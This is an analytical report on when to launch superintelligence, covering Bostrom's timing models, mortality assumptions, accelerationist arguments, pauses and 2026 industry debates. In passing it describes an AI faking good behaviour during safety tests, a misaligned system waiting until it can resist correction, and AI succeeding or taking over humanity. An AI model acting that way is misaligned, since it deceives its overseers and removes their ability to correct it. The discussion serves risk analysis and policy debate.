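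As in the comparison of the two paths, the size of the benefits cancels out, so even an infinitely good outcome would be no reason to launch at once at a risk of 50 per cent. The wait should end when the risk falls to a level that depends on how fast people die and how fast safety improves. The starting risk affects only how long the wait lasts.

The rule also converts the acceptable losses calculated earlier into years of delay. When control cuts the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, a delay is worthwhile if it destroys no more than about 16 per cent of the benefits. If a fortieth of today's people die each year, the delay can last about seven years.

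The rule gives no value to the years people live before the launch, and it assumes that safety improves at a steady pace and that developers know the risk. It also leaves out future generations, rivals who might launch first, and outcomes in which people survive but lose control.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's basic model adds the value of life before the launch. Life expectancy, if the launch comes after t years, is

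(1 − exp(−m0 × t)) / m0 + exp(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first term counts the years people can expect to live before the launch and the second the years after it. As before, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Because the years before the launch now have some value, the best waits are slightly longer than under the simple rule, at 8 months instead of 5 for a starting risk of 20 per cent. These are some of his results:

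| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still worthwhile. A reader who rebuilt the model found one misprint in Bostrom's full table. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 31 years, not the 14 printed.

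Discounting later years at 3 per cent lengthens the waits, because the distant centuries of life that a launch might bring count for less. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20 per cent and to 11 years for one of 50 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, discounting favours a shorter wait, because each year of waiting postpones the better life. The best wait then falls to zero for the 20 per cent risk and to 6.7 years for the 50 per cent risk.

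Greater benefits can shorten the wait only up to a point. Appendix C of Bostrom's paper shows that launching at once is best only if the risk is below a fixed limit, however good life after the launch would be. With a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, that limit is about 34 per cent.

Even at the best launch date, the remaining risk can be high. Bostrom gives figures for a version of his model with discounting, doubled quality of life and diminishing returns to longer life. If the starting risk is 50 per cent or more and safety improves by 10 per cent a year, launching at the best date still has about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. If safety improves by 50 per cent a year, the chance is about 4 per cent. In this model, faster safety research therefore helps people far more than a longer wait at the same pace.

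Nobody has measured how fast safety improves, and it may not improve steadily. The model treats risk as depending only on the date, but it also depends on what developers build. A system launched after ten years of waiting might be much more capable than one launched today. If capabilities grow faster than safeguards, the risk rises during the wait, so a delay improves safety only if it also slows the growth of capabilities.

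### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before AGI exists from the time between its creation and its wide deployment. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors in the first period, but in the second they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress once AGI exists, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

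In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months after AGI arrives, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five more years, and 2 per cent a year after that. In the first 16 months, the risk drops to 52 per cent of its level when AGI arrived, and it then takes another five years to reach 40 per cent. This table shows the best pause after AGI arrives if safety improves by 5 per cent a year before AGI arrives. The starting risk is the risk of a launch today.

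| AGI arrives | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 4 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1 month | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | no pause | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses end after 1.3 years because the burst of progress ends then. A different guess about how long the burst lasts would change the length of those pauses.

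Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years and a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years before AGI would normally have arrived. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully, when extra time improves safety the most.

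The advice to slow down at the end is the more convincing half. Testing the actual system before relying on it makes sense whatever the exact numbers. But the plan assumes that an AGI is fairly safe while developers are studying it. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests and other internal work. A much more capable system could do serious harm before anyone decided to launch it. Developers would also be tempted to use it to build its successor, which could start recursive self-improvement during the period Bostrom sets aside for caution.

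Hurrying means accepting a higher risk, which is not clear from the slogan. In the ten-year example, hurrying and then pausing for 1.3 years means launching at a risk of about 26 per cent. Letting AGI arrive on its normal date and then pausing for the same time would lower the risk to about 16 per cent. Hurrying is better only if preventing ten years of ordinary deaths and reaching a better life sooner outweigh the extra ten percentage points of risk.

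### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date makes little sense if developers can find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, they don't know this at first. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

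The first test would come about ten weeks after AGI arrives, when safety work has brought the average risk down from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass would lower the developers' estimate of the risk to about 24 per cent, and a failure would raise it to about 64 per cent. They would update their estimate after each test and launch when further waiting no longer seemed worthwhile.

If AGI arrived now, with safety progress as in the table above, developers following the best policy would launch a system that started at 1 per cent risk after 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99 per cent after 8.9 years. Without tests, they would have to choose one waiting time for all systems, and the best would be 3.9 years. Testing lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent in this scenario. In another, it shortens the average wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. Testing improves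 the expected result in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 4 per cent.

Bostrom deliberately made these tests infrequent and weak, so better ones could be worth much more. But he also assumed that the AI would not fake good behaviour during them. A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends could pass repeatedly, and each pass would make developers more confident in a dangerous system. As Bostrom points out, tests are worthless unless the people in charge let the results change their decision.

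### How many people die while the world waits?

The yearly mortality of 1/40 is the weakest assumption in these models. In a population of about 8 billion, it implies more than 200 million deaths a year. That is about three times the actual number, which is about 62 million, or 0.8 per cent of the population.

The discrepancy arises because Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk of death, whereas real mortality is low for most people now and rises as they age. Whether to wait one more year depends on how many people will die during that year. This is especially true in his model, where superintelligence would restore the old to youth, so a 75-year-old and a 15-year-old stand to gain the same centuries of life.

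With a mortality of 0.8 per cent, the best time to launch under the simple rule is when the risk has fallen to about 7 per cent instead of 19. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, that means waiting about ten years instead of five months.

A constant 0.8 per cent is too low for a long wait, however, because today's people will grow older. Suppose instead that their mortality starts at 0.8 per cent and rises by 0.06 percentage points a year, which would give the average person about 40 more years, as Bostrom assumes. The same rule then gives these results for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year:

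| Yearly mortality of today's people | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% (1/40) | 5 months | 9 years | 19% |
| 0.8%, rising with age | 6.5 years | 13 years | 10% and 13% |
| Constant 0.8% | 10 years | 19 years | 7% |

The rising rate is a rough approximation, but it is closer to real mortality than either constant rate. It also makes the decision matter more. With a constant mortality of 1/40 and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait is five months, which leaves the share of people who reach a good outcome at about 80 per cent. With a constant 0.8 per cent, waiting ten years raises that share to 86 per cent.

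The correction can also reverse the advice to hurry towards AGI. In the ten-year example, with annual mortality of 1/40, hurrying gives 72 per cent of today's people a good outcome and the slower route gives 64 per cent. With mortality of 0.8 per cent a year, the slower route leads by 77 per cent to 73, and it stays slightly ahead if mortality rises with age. Adding Bostrom's 3 per cent discounting and a doubled quality of life favours hurrying again, so the case for "swift to harbor" then depends more on impatience than on the deaths that delay would cause.

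Bostrom acknowledges that old people have more reason to want an early launch than young ones, but he doesn't account for mortality rising as today's population ages. He does consider sudden changes in mortality when AGI arrives. If mortality then fell to 1/1,400 without superintelligence, the best pause with a starting risk of 50 per cent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years if AGI arrived now, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. If mortality doubled to 1/20, because of new weapons for example, the best pause with a starting risk of 20 per cent would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. He thinks a dramatic rise in mortality is more likely than a dramatic fall, since new medicines take years to reach most people.

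Neither Häggström nor the readers who debated the paper on the forum LessWrong discussed the constant 1/40. One reader complained that Bostrom says a breakthrough against ageing would make it best to wait much longer, but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that medical progress against ageing had been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and admitted that he had no numbers to offer.

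### What the critics said

Like the break-even calculation, the timing models leave out what people want for humanity after their deaths. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but concludes that it roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents and the old care about their grandchildren. Häggström replies that this covers only people already alive, while he also cares about future generations. He also faults the paper for not mentioning consent.

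Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. The reader who found the misprint asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, people maximize their own life expectancy by launching after 8 months, which gives them 1,120 years on average. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. In every case in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years. The delays can be this long because life expectancy in the model falls slowly once the best date has passed.

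Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while leaving himself a way to retreat. If anyone calls the advice reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Jan Kulveit, a LessWrong reader, similarly predicted that people would cite the paper as general support for acceleration and forget its assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. He told another critic that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a particular moral position, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

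That defence is fair for the calculations but weaker for the slogan and the comparison with surgery, which readers will naturally take as advice. In the discussion, though, Bostrom wrote that even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively.

The recommended wait ends once the risk has fallen to the level at which launching is best. A reader objected that if the best delay is three years today, it will be three years again next year, because the calculation always considers whoever is alive at the time. This overlooks the fall in risk during that year. Bostrom writes that a wait could still go on forever, because people often put off an unpleasant step each time its date arrives.

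### Waiting when a choice is irreversible

Economists have studied a related problem, in which society learns about a technology's dangers over time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity growth but might cause a disaster. If it does, industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe.

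Confidence in a technology's safety grows with each year that passes without trouble. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, and that the danger, if it exists, has a 20 per cent chance of becoming apparent each year. After five years without trouble, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 25 per cent, and after ten years to about 10 per cent. An industry that adopts it at once gives up the option of waiting for this better information, which is a loss even if the technology later proves harmless.

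Their most surprising result is that society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly if the damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's productivity. Higher growth makes the technology more useful, but it also means that more is at stake if something goes wrong. This supports the argument that large benefits alone do not justify haste, without assuming that anyone's survival is at risk.

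The result holds only if harm is hard to reverse, damage grows along with the benefits, and people learn something while they wait. Superintelligence clearly meets the first condition and probably the second. The third is doubtful because a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, so years without trouble would be weak evidence of safety. People would have to learn from less capable systems and from deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. If only wide use could reveal the danger, waiting would teach them little, and a small reversible trial would be more useful than a long pause.

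### When faster progress could be safer

Besides individual deaths and postponed benefits, waiting can prolong other threats to everyone, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can therefore lower the total risk of extinction, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

Their argument starts from what they call state risk, a danger that continues for as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a period in which the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. If the period lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 4.9 per cent. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the yearly risk would continue indefinitely and extinction would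 eventually become almost certain.

This works only if the world is safer afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it may be, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. The strength of this effect depends on γ, as in Jones's model. If γ is above 1, then under well-chosen policy the yearly risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain eventually. In their example, where γ is 1.5, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

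The result also requires progress to speed up in all technologies. If AI advanced faster while vaccines, computer security and alignment research kept their old pace, the total risk could rise. Good policy is needed too, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. They consider the estimate much too low because it leaves out regulation and work with other aims, but actual spending would have to be thousands of times higher than the estimate to approach the several per cent of output that Jones calculated for AI alone.

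For superintelligence, the most important condition is that the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, not from moving to the next one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger of moving to the next level transition risk, and their result is ambiguous for this kind of risk. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however fast it arrives, as in Jones's model of AI, speed does not change the total risk. If doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly risk, for instance because there is less time for testing, faster progress raises the total unless policy responds strongly enough. The launch in Bostrom's models is a transition risk of this second sort, because it becomes safer the longer researchers work on it.

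The simple rule can include both kinds of risk. If superintelligence would end a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent from other causes, waiting prolongs that risk, so m rises from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best wait shortens only from about ten years to nine. Someone who cared solely about humanity's survival would leave out individual deaths and set m at 0.1 per cent. They would wait about 29 years, until the launch risk was below 1 per cent. If the yearly extinction risk from other causes were 1 per cent, they would wait only about eight years.

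## Accelerationist objections to slowing or controlling development

Any model of the best launch date assumes that somebody can choose the date, use the extra time well and then let development go ahead. Accelerationists doubt this. They want developers to build AI as fast as possible because they think slowing it does more harm than good. Their reasons differ widely, so a good reply to one accelerationist may not answer the others.

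### What accelerationists believe

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the moral case against slowing AI in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A critic writing in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end, and Andreessen's standard applies to those too. About 0.8 per cent of humanity dies each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, and only people alive now count, a year's delay therefore saves lives if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

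Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, and others base effective accelerationism (e/acc) on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, life does this by replicating, intelligence helps life find new resources, and capitalism directs resources to the organisations that use them best. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process, and they feel no particular allegiance to biological life.

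A reader of the post replied with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to feed younger organisms. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die. What tends to happen does not by itself determine what ought to happen, so e/acc also needs the premise that capturing more energy is good. That premise seems false as it stands, because a forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a living forest does, and this does not make the fire better.

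Its supporters could answer that they value intelligence and growth for their own sake. Many people would sympathise, but then the physics no longer supports the conclusion, and it matters a great deal what the future intelligence is like. The *Notes* dismiss the worry that it might be unconscious by predicting that conscious minds would outcompete "zombie" ones, but they offer no evidence for this.

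In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people have little choice about how technology develops. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot stop it reaching the valley floor. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

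They add that bans fail when a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They think human cloning is a weak counterexample because it would take decades to benefit anyone.

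These cases support a weaker conclusion than the essay's title. Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor holding back delays a technology very little, but it doesn't show what would happen if all the leading inventors held back together. The essay's strongest example is nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite efforts to stop them. Yet only nine countries have them today, and many others that could build them have chosen not to. Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. In *Technocalvinism*, an article for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago replies that people have steered technology before, and calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy.

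Barnett and colleagues accept that society may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and rule out only giving it up entirely. A controlled path needs only delay, so even if they are right that full automation is inevitable, that is no reason to hurry. To justify speed, they need their other claim, that full automation is desirable. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a writer who largely shares their determinism complains that they support this claim with a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no argument.

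Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and thinks it would be acceptable for AI to succeed humanity. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over, and he encourages people to see such successors as offspring to be proud of. He has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, asks what would make a successor "worthy".

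The last step of Sutton's argument is the most doubtful. The cleverest people rarely run countries, because laws and institutions limit what cleverness can achieve. But humans came to dominate chimpanzees, and a superintelligence might exceed us by a similar margin. Patel accepted all four steps but questioned Sutton's optimism. He said that if people knew the next human generation would be Nazis, kinship would not make them comfortable handing over power. Sutton agreed that succession could turn out well or badly, and said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". An uncontrolled path does not meet that standard, because it could impose succession on people who do not want it.

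### Would control concentrate power?

Some opponents of regulation fear the people who would control AI more than the AI itself. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To slow AI development, somebody must be able to stop other people from doing it.
2. That power would be extremely valuable, so companies and politicians would try to capture it.
3. Whoever captured it could keep the most capable AI for themselves.
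4. Nobody else might then be strong enough to take the power back.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Meta's chief scientist, signed a petition asking the US government to help create ways to pace development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered that preaching doom and centralising control were more dangerous, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (虎嗅网, 2026).

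The argument is strongest against a licensing authority or a ban. Other controls give nobody the power to decide who may build AI. A law can require every developer to publish its safety tests, admit outside auditors or pay for the harm it causes. If the cost is low enough, a new company can comply as well as an established one.

An uncontrolled path can concentrate power too, especially if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two developers follow the same course, one three months behind the other. The first doubling of capability takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on. After a year the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. After 21 months it is twice as capable, and after 23 months four times, even though the rival has made no mistakes and is still only three months behind. If progress accelerated like this, a free market in AI could end with a single winner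 that no regulator had chosen. If each doubling took the same time, the ratio would stay constant and this danger would be much smaller.

Ball regards concentrated power as the most serious long-run risk from AI, but does not recommend maximum decentralisation. He points to the founders of the United States, who tried to set centres of power against one another so that none could dominate. He also thinks power would be badly balanced in a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions. He would limit collective action to a small class of serious risks and keep it as modest as possible. The objection is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid a single authority that exempts itself from its own rules than to have no rules.

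### Nuclear power and rules that outlast their reason

Accelerationists usually cite civil nuclear power as a warning about safety regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American regulators tightened their requirements, reactors took longer and cost more to build, and utilities almost stopped ordering them. Coal plants kept running in their place. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution, so rules intended to save lives may have led to many deaths.

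Accelerationists argue that temporary restrictions on AI could become permanent because officials add rules more readily than they remove them. The public blames officials for accidents but seldom for benefits that never arrive. Companies that have already paid to comply with the rules may also defend them, because these keep out new competitors.

Regulation explains only part of nuclear power's decline. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected. Barnett and colleagues add that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric plants could do the same job for nearly the same price. Nothing else could do the job of a superintelligence, so the pressure to lift restrictions on it would be far greater.

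That explanation makes it hard to argue both that AI is too useful for any restriction to hold and that restrictions on it would outlast the reason for them. If governments can hold AI back for generations, its development is not inevitable.

Weak rules could also do more lasting harm with superintelligence than with nuclear power. Even the worst reactor accidents left most of the world unharmed, and engineers could study them and build safer reactors. That makes it easier to conclude in hindsight that nuclear rules were too strict. If weak rules led to an irreversible loss of control over a superintelligence, nobody could correct the mistake.

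The nuclear case is still a good argument for writing rules that can change. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, raised a current example in October 2026. He warned that a bill he attributes to Anthropic would eventually cover much smaller companies, because it would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier system, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 million today would cost about $300,000 in ten years, and a small start-up could cross the threshold. Lawmakers could prevent this with a threshold that rises automatically or a law that expires unless they renew it. Rules of this kind do not always stay fixed. American officials raised their old export threshold for "high-performance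 computers" six times in a decade.

### Learning from mistakes

Accelerationists also argue that many independent developers correct errors faster than any central authority. The Free Market Futurist approvingly quotes Andreessen's manifesto, which describes the market economy as "a discovery machine". The e/acc version cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. The *Notes* argue that regulators reduce variety and rely on crude models of a system too complex to predict. A mistake at the top of a hierarchy also affects everyone below.

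This is a good argument for most technologies. If 20 companies try 20 designs, only one needs to work, and the other companies can copy it. A planner who picks a single design may pick badly.

But average fitness rises in Fisher's theorem because the less fit leave fewer descendants. Similarly, bad companies in a market fail while others survive and learn. There is only one humanity, so selection has no alternatives to act on, and an error that killed or permanently disempowered everyone would leave nobody to learn from it.

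When mistakes are irreversible, more developers can mean more danger. If ten developers each run an independent 2 per cent risk of such a mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If competition led each developer to halve its risk, the total would still be almost 10 per cent. A single project with the original 2 per cent risk would be safer, unless the lack of rivals made it so careless that its risk rose above 10 per cent. This could happen because a monopolist has nobody outside to point out its faults.

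Trial and error is valuable as long as the errors are recoverable. The AI incidents of 2026 were recoverable, and the companies responded by pausing some work and adding safeguards. Regulators could let developers experiment freely in most areas and restrict only work that might cause irreversible harm, but it is difficult to identify that work before anyone has seen the harm.

### Unused computing power

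A pause could also make the next advance more dangerous. If a government stops developers from training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, unused capability builds up, which researchers call an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use the overhang all at once.

Suppose better and more plentiful chips multiply the available computing power by 1.5 each year, and better algorithms double what developers can do with it. Effective computing power then triples every year. If both trends continued during a five-year pause, developers could afterward train a model with 243 times (3^5) as much effective computing power as before. If algorithms stopped improving during the pause, the increase would be about eightfold.

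AI at the end of the pause would probably be no more capable than it would have been by then without the pause. But the world would lose experience with the models in between, on which researchers could have tested their safeguards. A five-year pause might gain very little and end with a leap in capability if researchers can make progress only by studying new models, but it could be very useful if they can learn much from existing ones.

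A government can also lift the pause gradually. If it let developers triple their effective computing power every six months, they would need another five years to use up the backlog, because chips and algorithms would still be improving. A long pause might also shrink the backlog, because companies that could not train larger models would buy fewer chips, although they would still need many to run existing models.

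The problem hardly arises with short delays. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. On the assumptions above, a six-week delay would add about 14 per cent to the computing power available to developers.

### How a pause can backfire

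An overhang is one of 14 ways in which Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond postponing the benefits. He gives no probabilities but calls the dangers "many and quite plausible". They fall into five groups:

| Mechanism | What could go wrong | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves elsewhere | Development continues in secret or in less careful countries; states cheat on an agreement, or fight over accusations of cheating; a security exemption moves the work to the military | Any control with gaps; the military shift requires an exemption |
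| Rules go wrong | Box-ticking crowds out real safety work; enforcement creates an apparatus that leads towards totalitarian rule; a short pause hardens into a permanent ban | Mostly bad design, but strict enforcement always needs some apparatus |
| People react badly | An early pause seems pointless; ignored warnings discredit those who gave them; activists turn to extremism; companies close ranks against safety researchers; states see AI's strategic value and race harder | Campaigns for a pause, sometimes even if no pause follows |
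| Progress piles up | A jump follows the pause | Pauses that stop training but leave chips and algorithms alone |
| The wait itself does harm | Recession makes people more hostile to one another; the world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce | Any long and effective slowdown |

Only the last group of harms comes with every serious slowdown, and even then a recession is far from certain. The timing models can include the longer exposure to other dangers by assigning more harm to each year of waiting. Gaps in coverage matter for any control that isn't worldwide. Most of the other harms depend on how governments design and end the pause. They could set conditions in advance for lifting it, apply it to military projects and limit what inspectors may look at.

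The remaining harms count against a pause even if they result from bad design, because governments often design policies badly. Anyone who proposes a pause should judge it by how governments are likely to carry it out. The same standard applies to proposals to race, which rely on companies to notice danger in time.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. It needs no new agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that leads now last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk of abuse. A worldwide ban could stop development everywhere, and for that reason Bostrom thinks it is the most likely to become permanent. He would also consider a shorter, fixed-term suspension of large training runs by the United States and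 China. He accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might do some good by increasing funding for safety research.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the accelerationists' fear of concentrated power but does not want to speed everything up. He complains that both sides offer too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained). He calls his alternative d/acc. Buterin (2025) explains in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* that the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential.

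"Differential" matters most of these words here. If people can change the order in which technologies arrive, they can try to have protections ready before the dangers. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) lists technologies to speed up, including computer security, defences against biological threats, better ways for the public to establish what is true, longevity research and decentralised AI. Better air filters, for instance, would make an engineered pandemic less deadly whoever started it, and nobody could use them to start one.

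It is less clear what d/acc would slow. Buterin dislikes AI that works for long stretches without people. In February 2026 he criticised a developer's autonomous agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. In his 2025 essay he prefers legal liability as a first step, but also describes an emergency measure that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Somebody would have to control that measure, which brings back the problem of concentrated power that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

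The general idea of d/acc is sound, and it fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's finding that faster progress makes the world safer only if protective technologies keep up. It works best where a tool helps defenders much more than attackers, but software that finds security flaws helps both. Decentralised AI also increases the number of developers who could make an irreversible mistake, as in the ten-developer example. And nobody knows whether any set of defences would hold against a misaligned superintelligence, so d/acc may reduce the damage from misuse much more than from loss of control.

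### Replies to the laboratories in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on companies to improve AI more slowly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists his three steps: companies should admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments should then try to include authoritarian states. Amodei also asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him.

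Sacks gave the other side's most detailed answer, telling the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary and to ask for nothing in return. Making products safe was their basic duty, and the request for an exemption felt like bargaining, he said, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview. He called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and opposed an industry-wide slowdown. But he accepted some controls on AI, welcoming transparency standards and audits if the auditors were truly independent.

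*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers. One advantage of liability is that courts do not need the power to decide who may build AI. It works less well for the largest harms, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. If an AI disaster killed 100 million people, the damage would be $1,000 trillion at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. A company worth $2 trillion could pay only 0.2 per cent of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to prevent the disaster.

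Sacks also attacked the laboratories' motives. He said in an interview that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later he suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off the new debate, had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, played down the risks. It is reasonable to ask who gains from a rule. Large laboratories might well gain from one that burdens smaller rivals, and chip companies gain from speed, but neither motive is evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

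Not everyone who wants fast progress opposed the call. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the case for pacing as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power gives accelerationists a reason to take this seriously, because if one accident can bring decades of restrictions, a little caution beforehand may lead to faster progress overall.

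On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing but leaves the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks asked. It has postponed its next model and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Neither step binds its competitors, and Amodei later called for a "speed limit" on AI development.

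## Competition between companies and states, and proposals for shared limits

When Anthropic postponed its next model, its competitors were free to use the time to catch up. Any company or country that slows down on its own takes this risk. Many people therefore think restraint is useless, or even dangerous, because a less careful rival will build superintelligence anyway and then control it.

### When the rival-first argument works

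The argument needs three things to be true:

- A rival is close enough to overtake a developer that slows down.
- The rival would not slow down as well.
- Whoever wins can control what it has built.

A developer with a two-year lead can spend one year on safety work and still finish first. The leader also loses little by slowing down if its rival would do the same. And if nobody can control the system, it hardly matters who builds it, because a superintelligence built in the United States would be as dangerous to Americans as one built in China.

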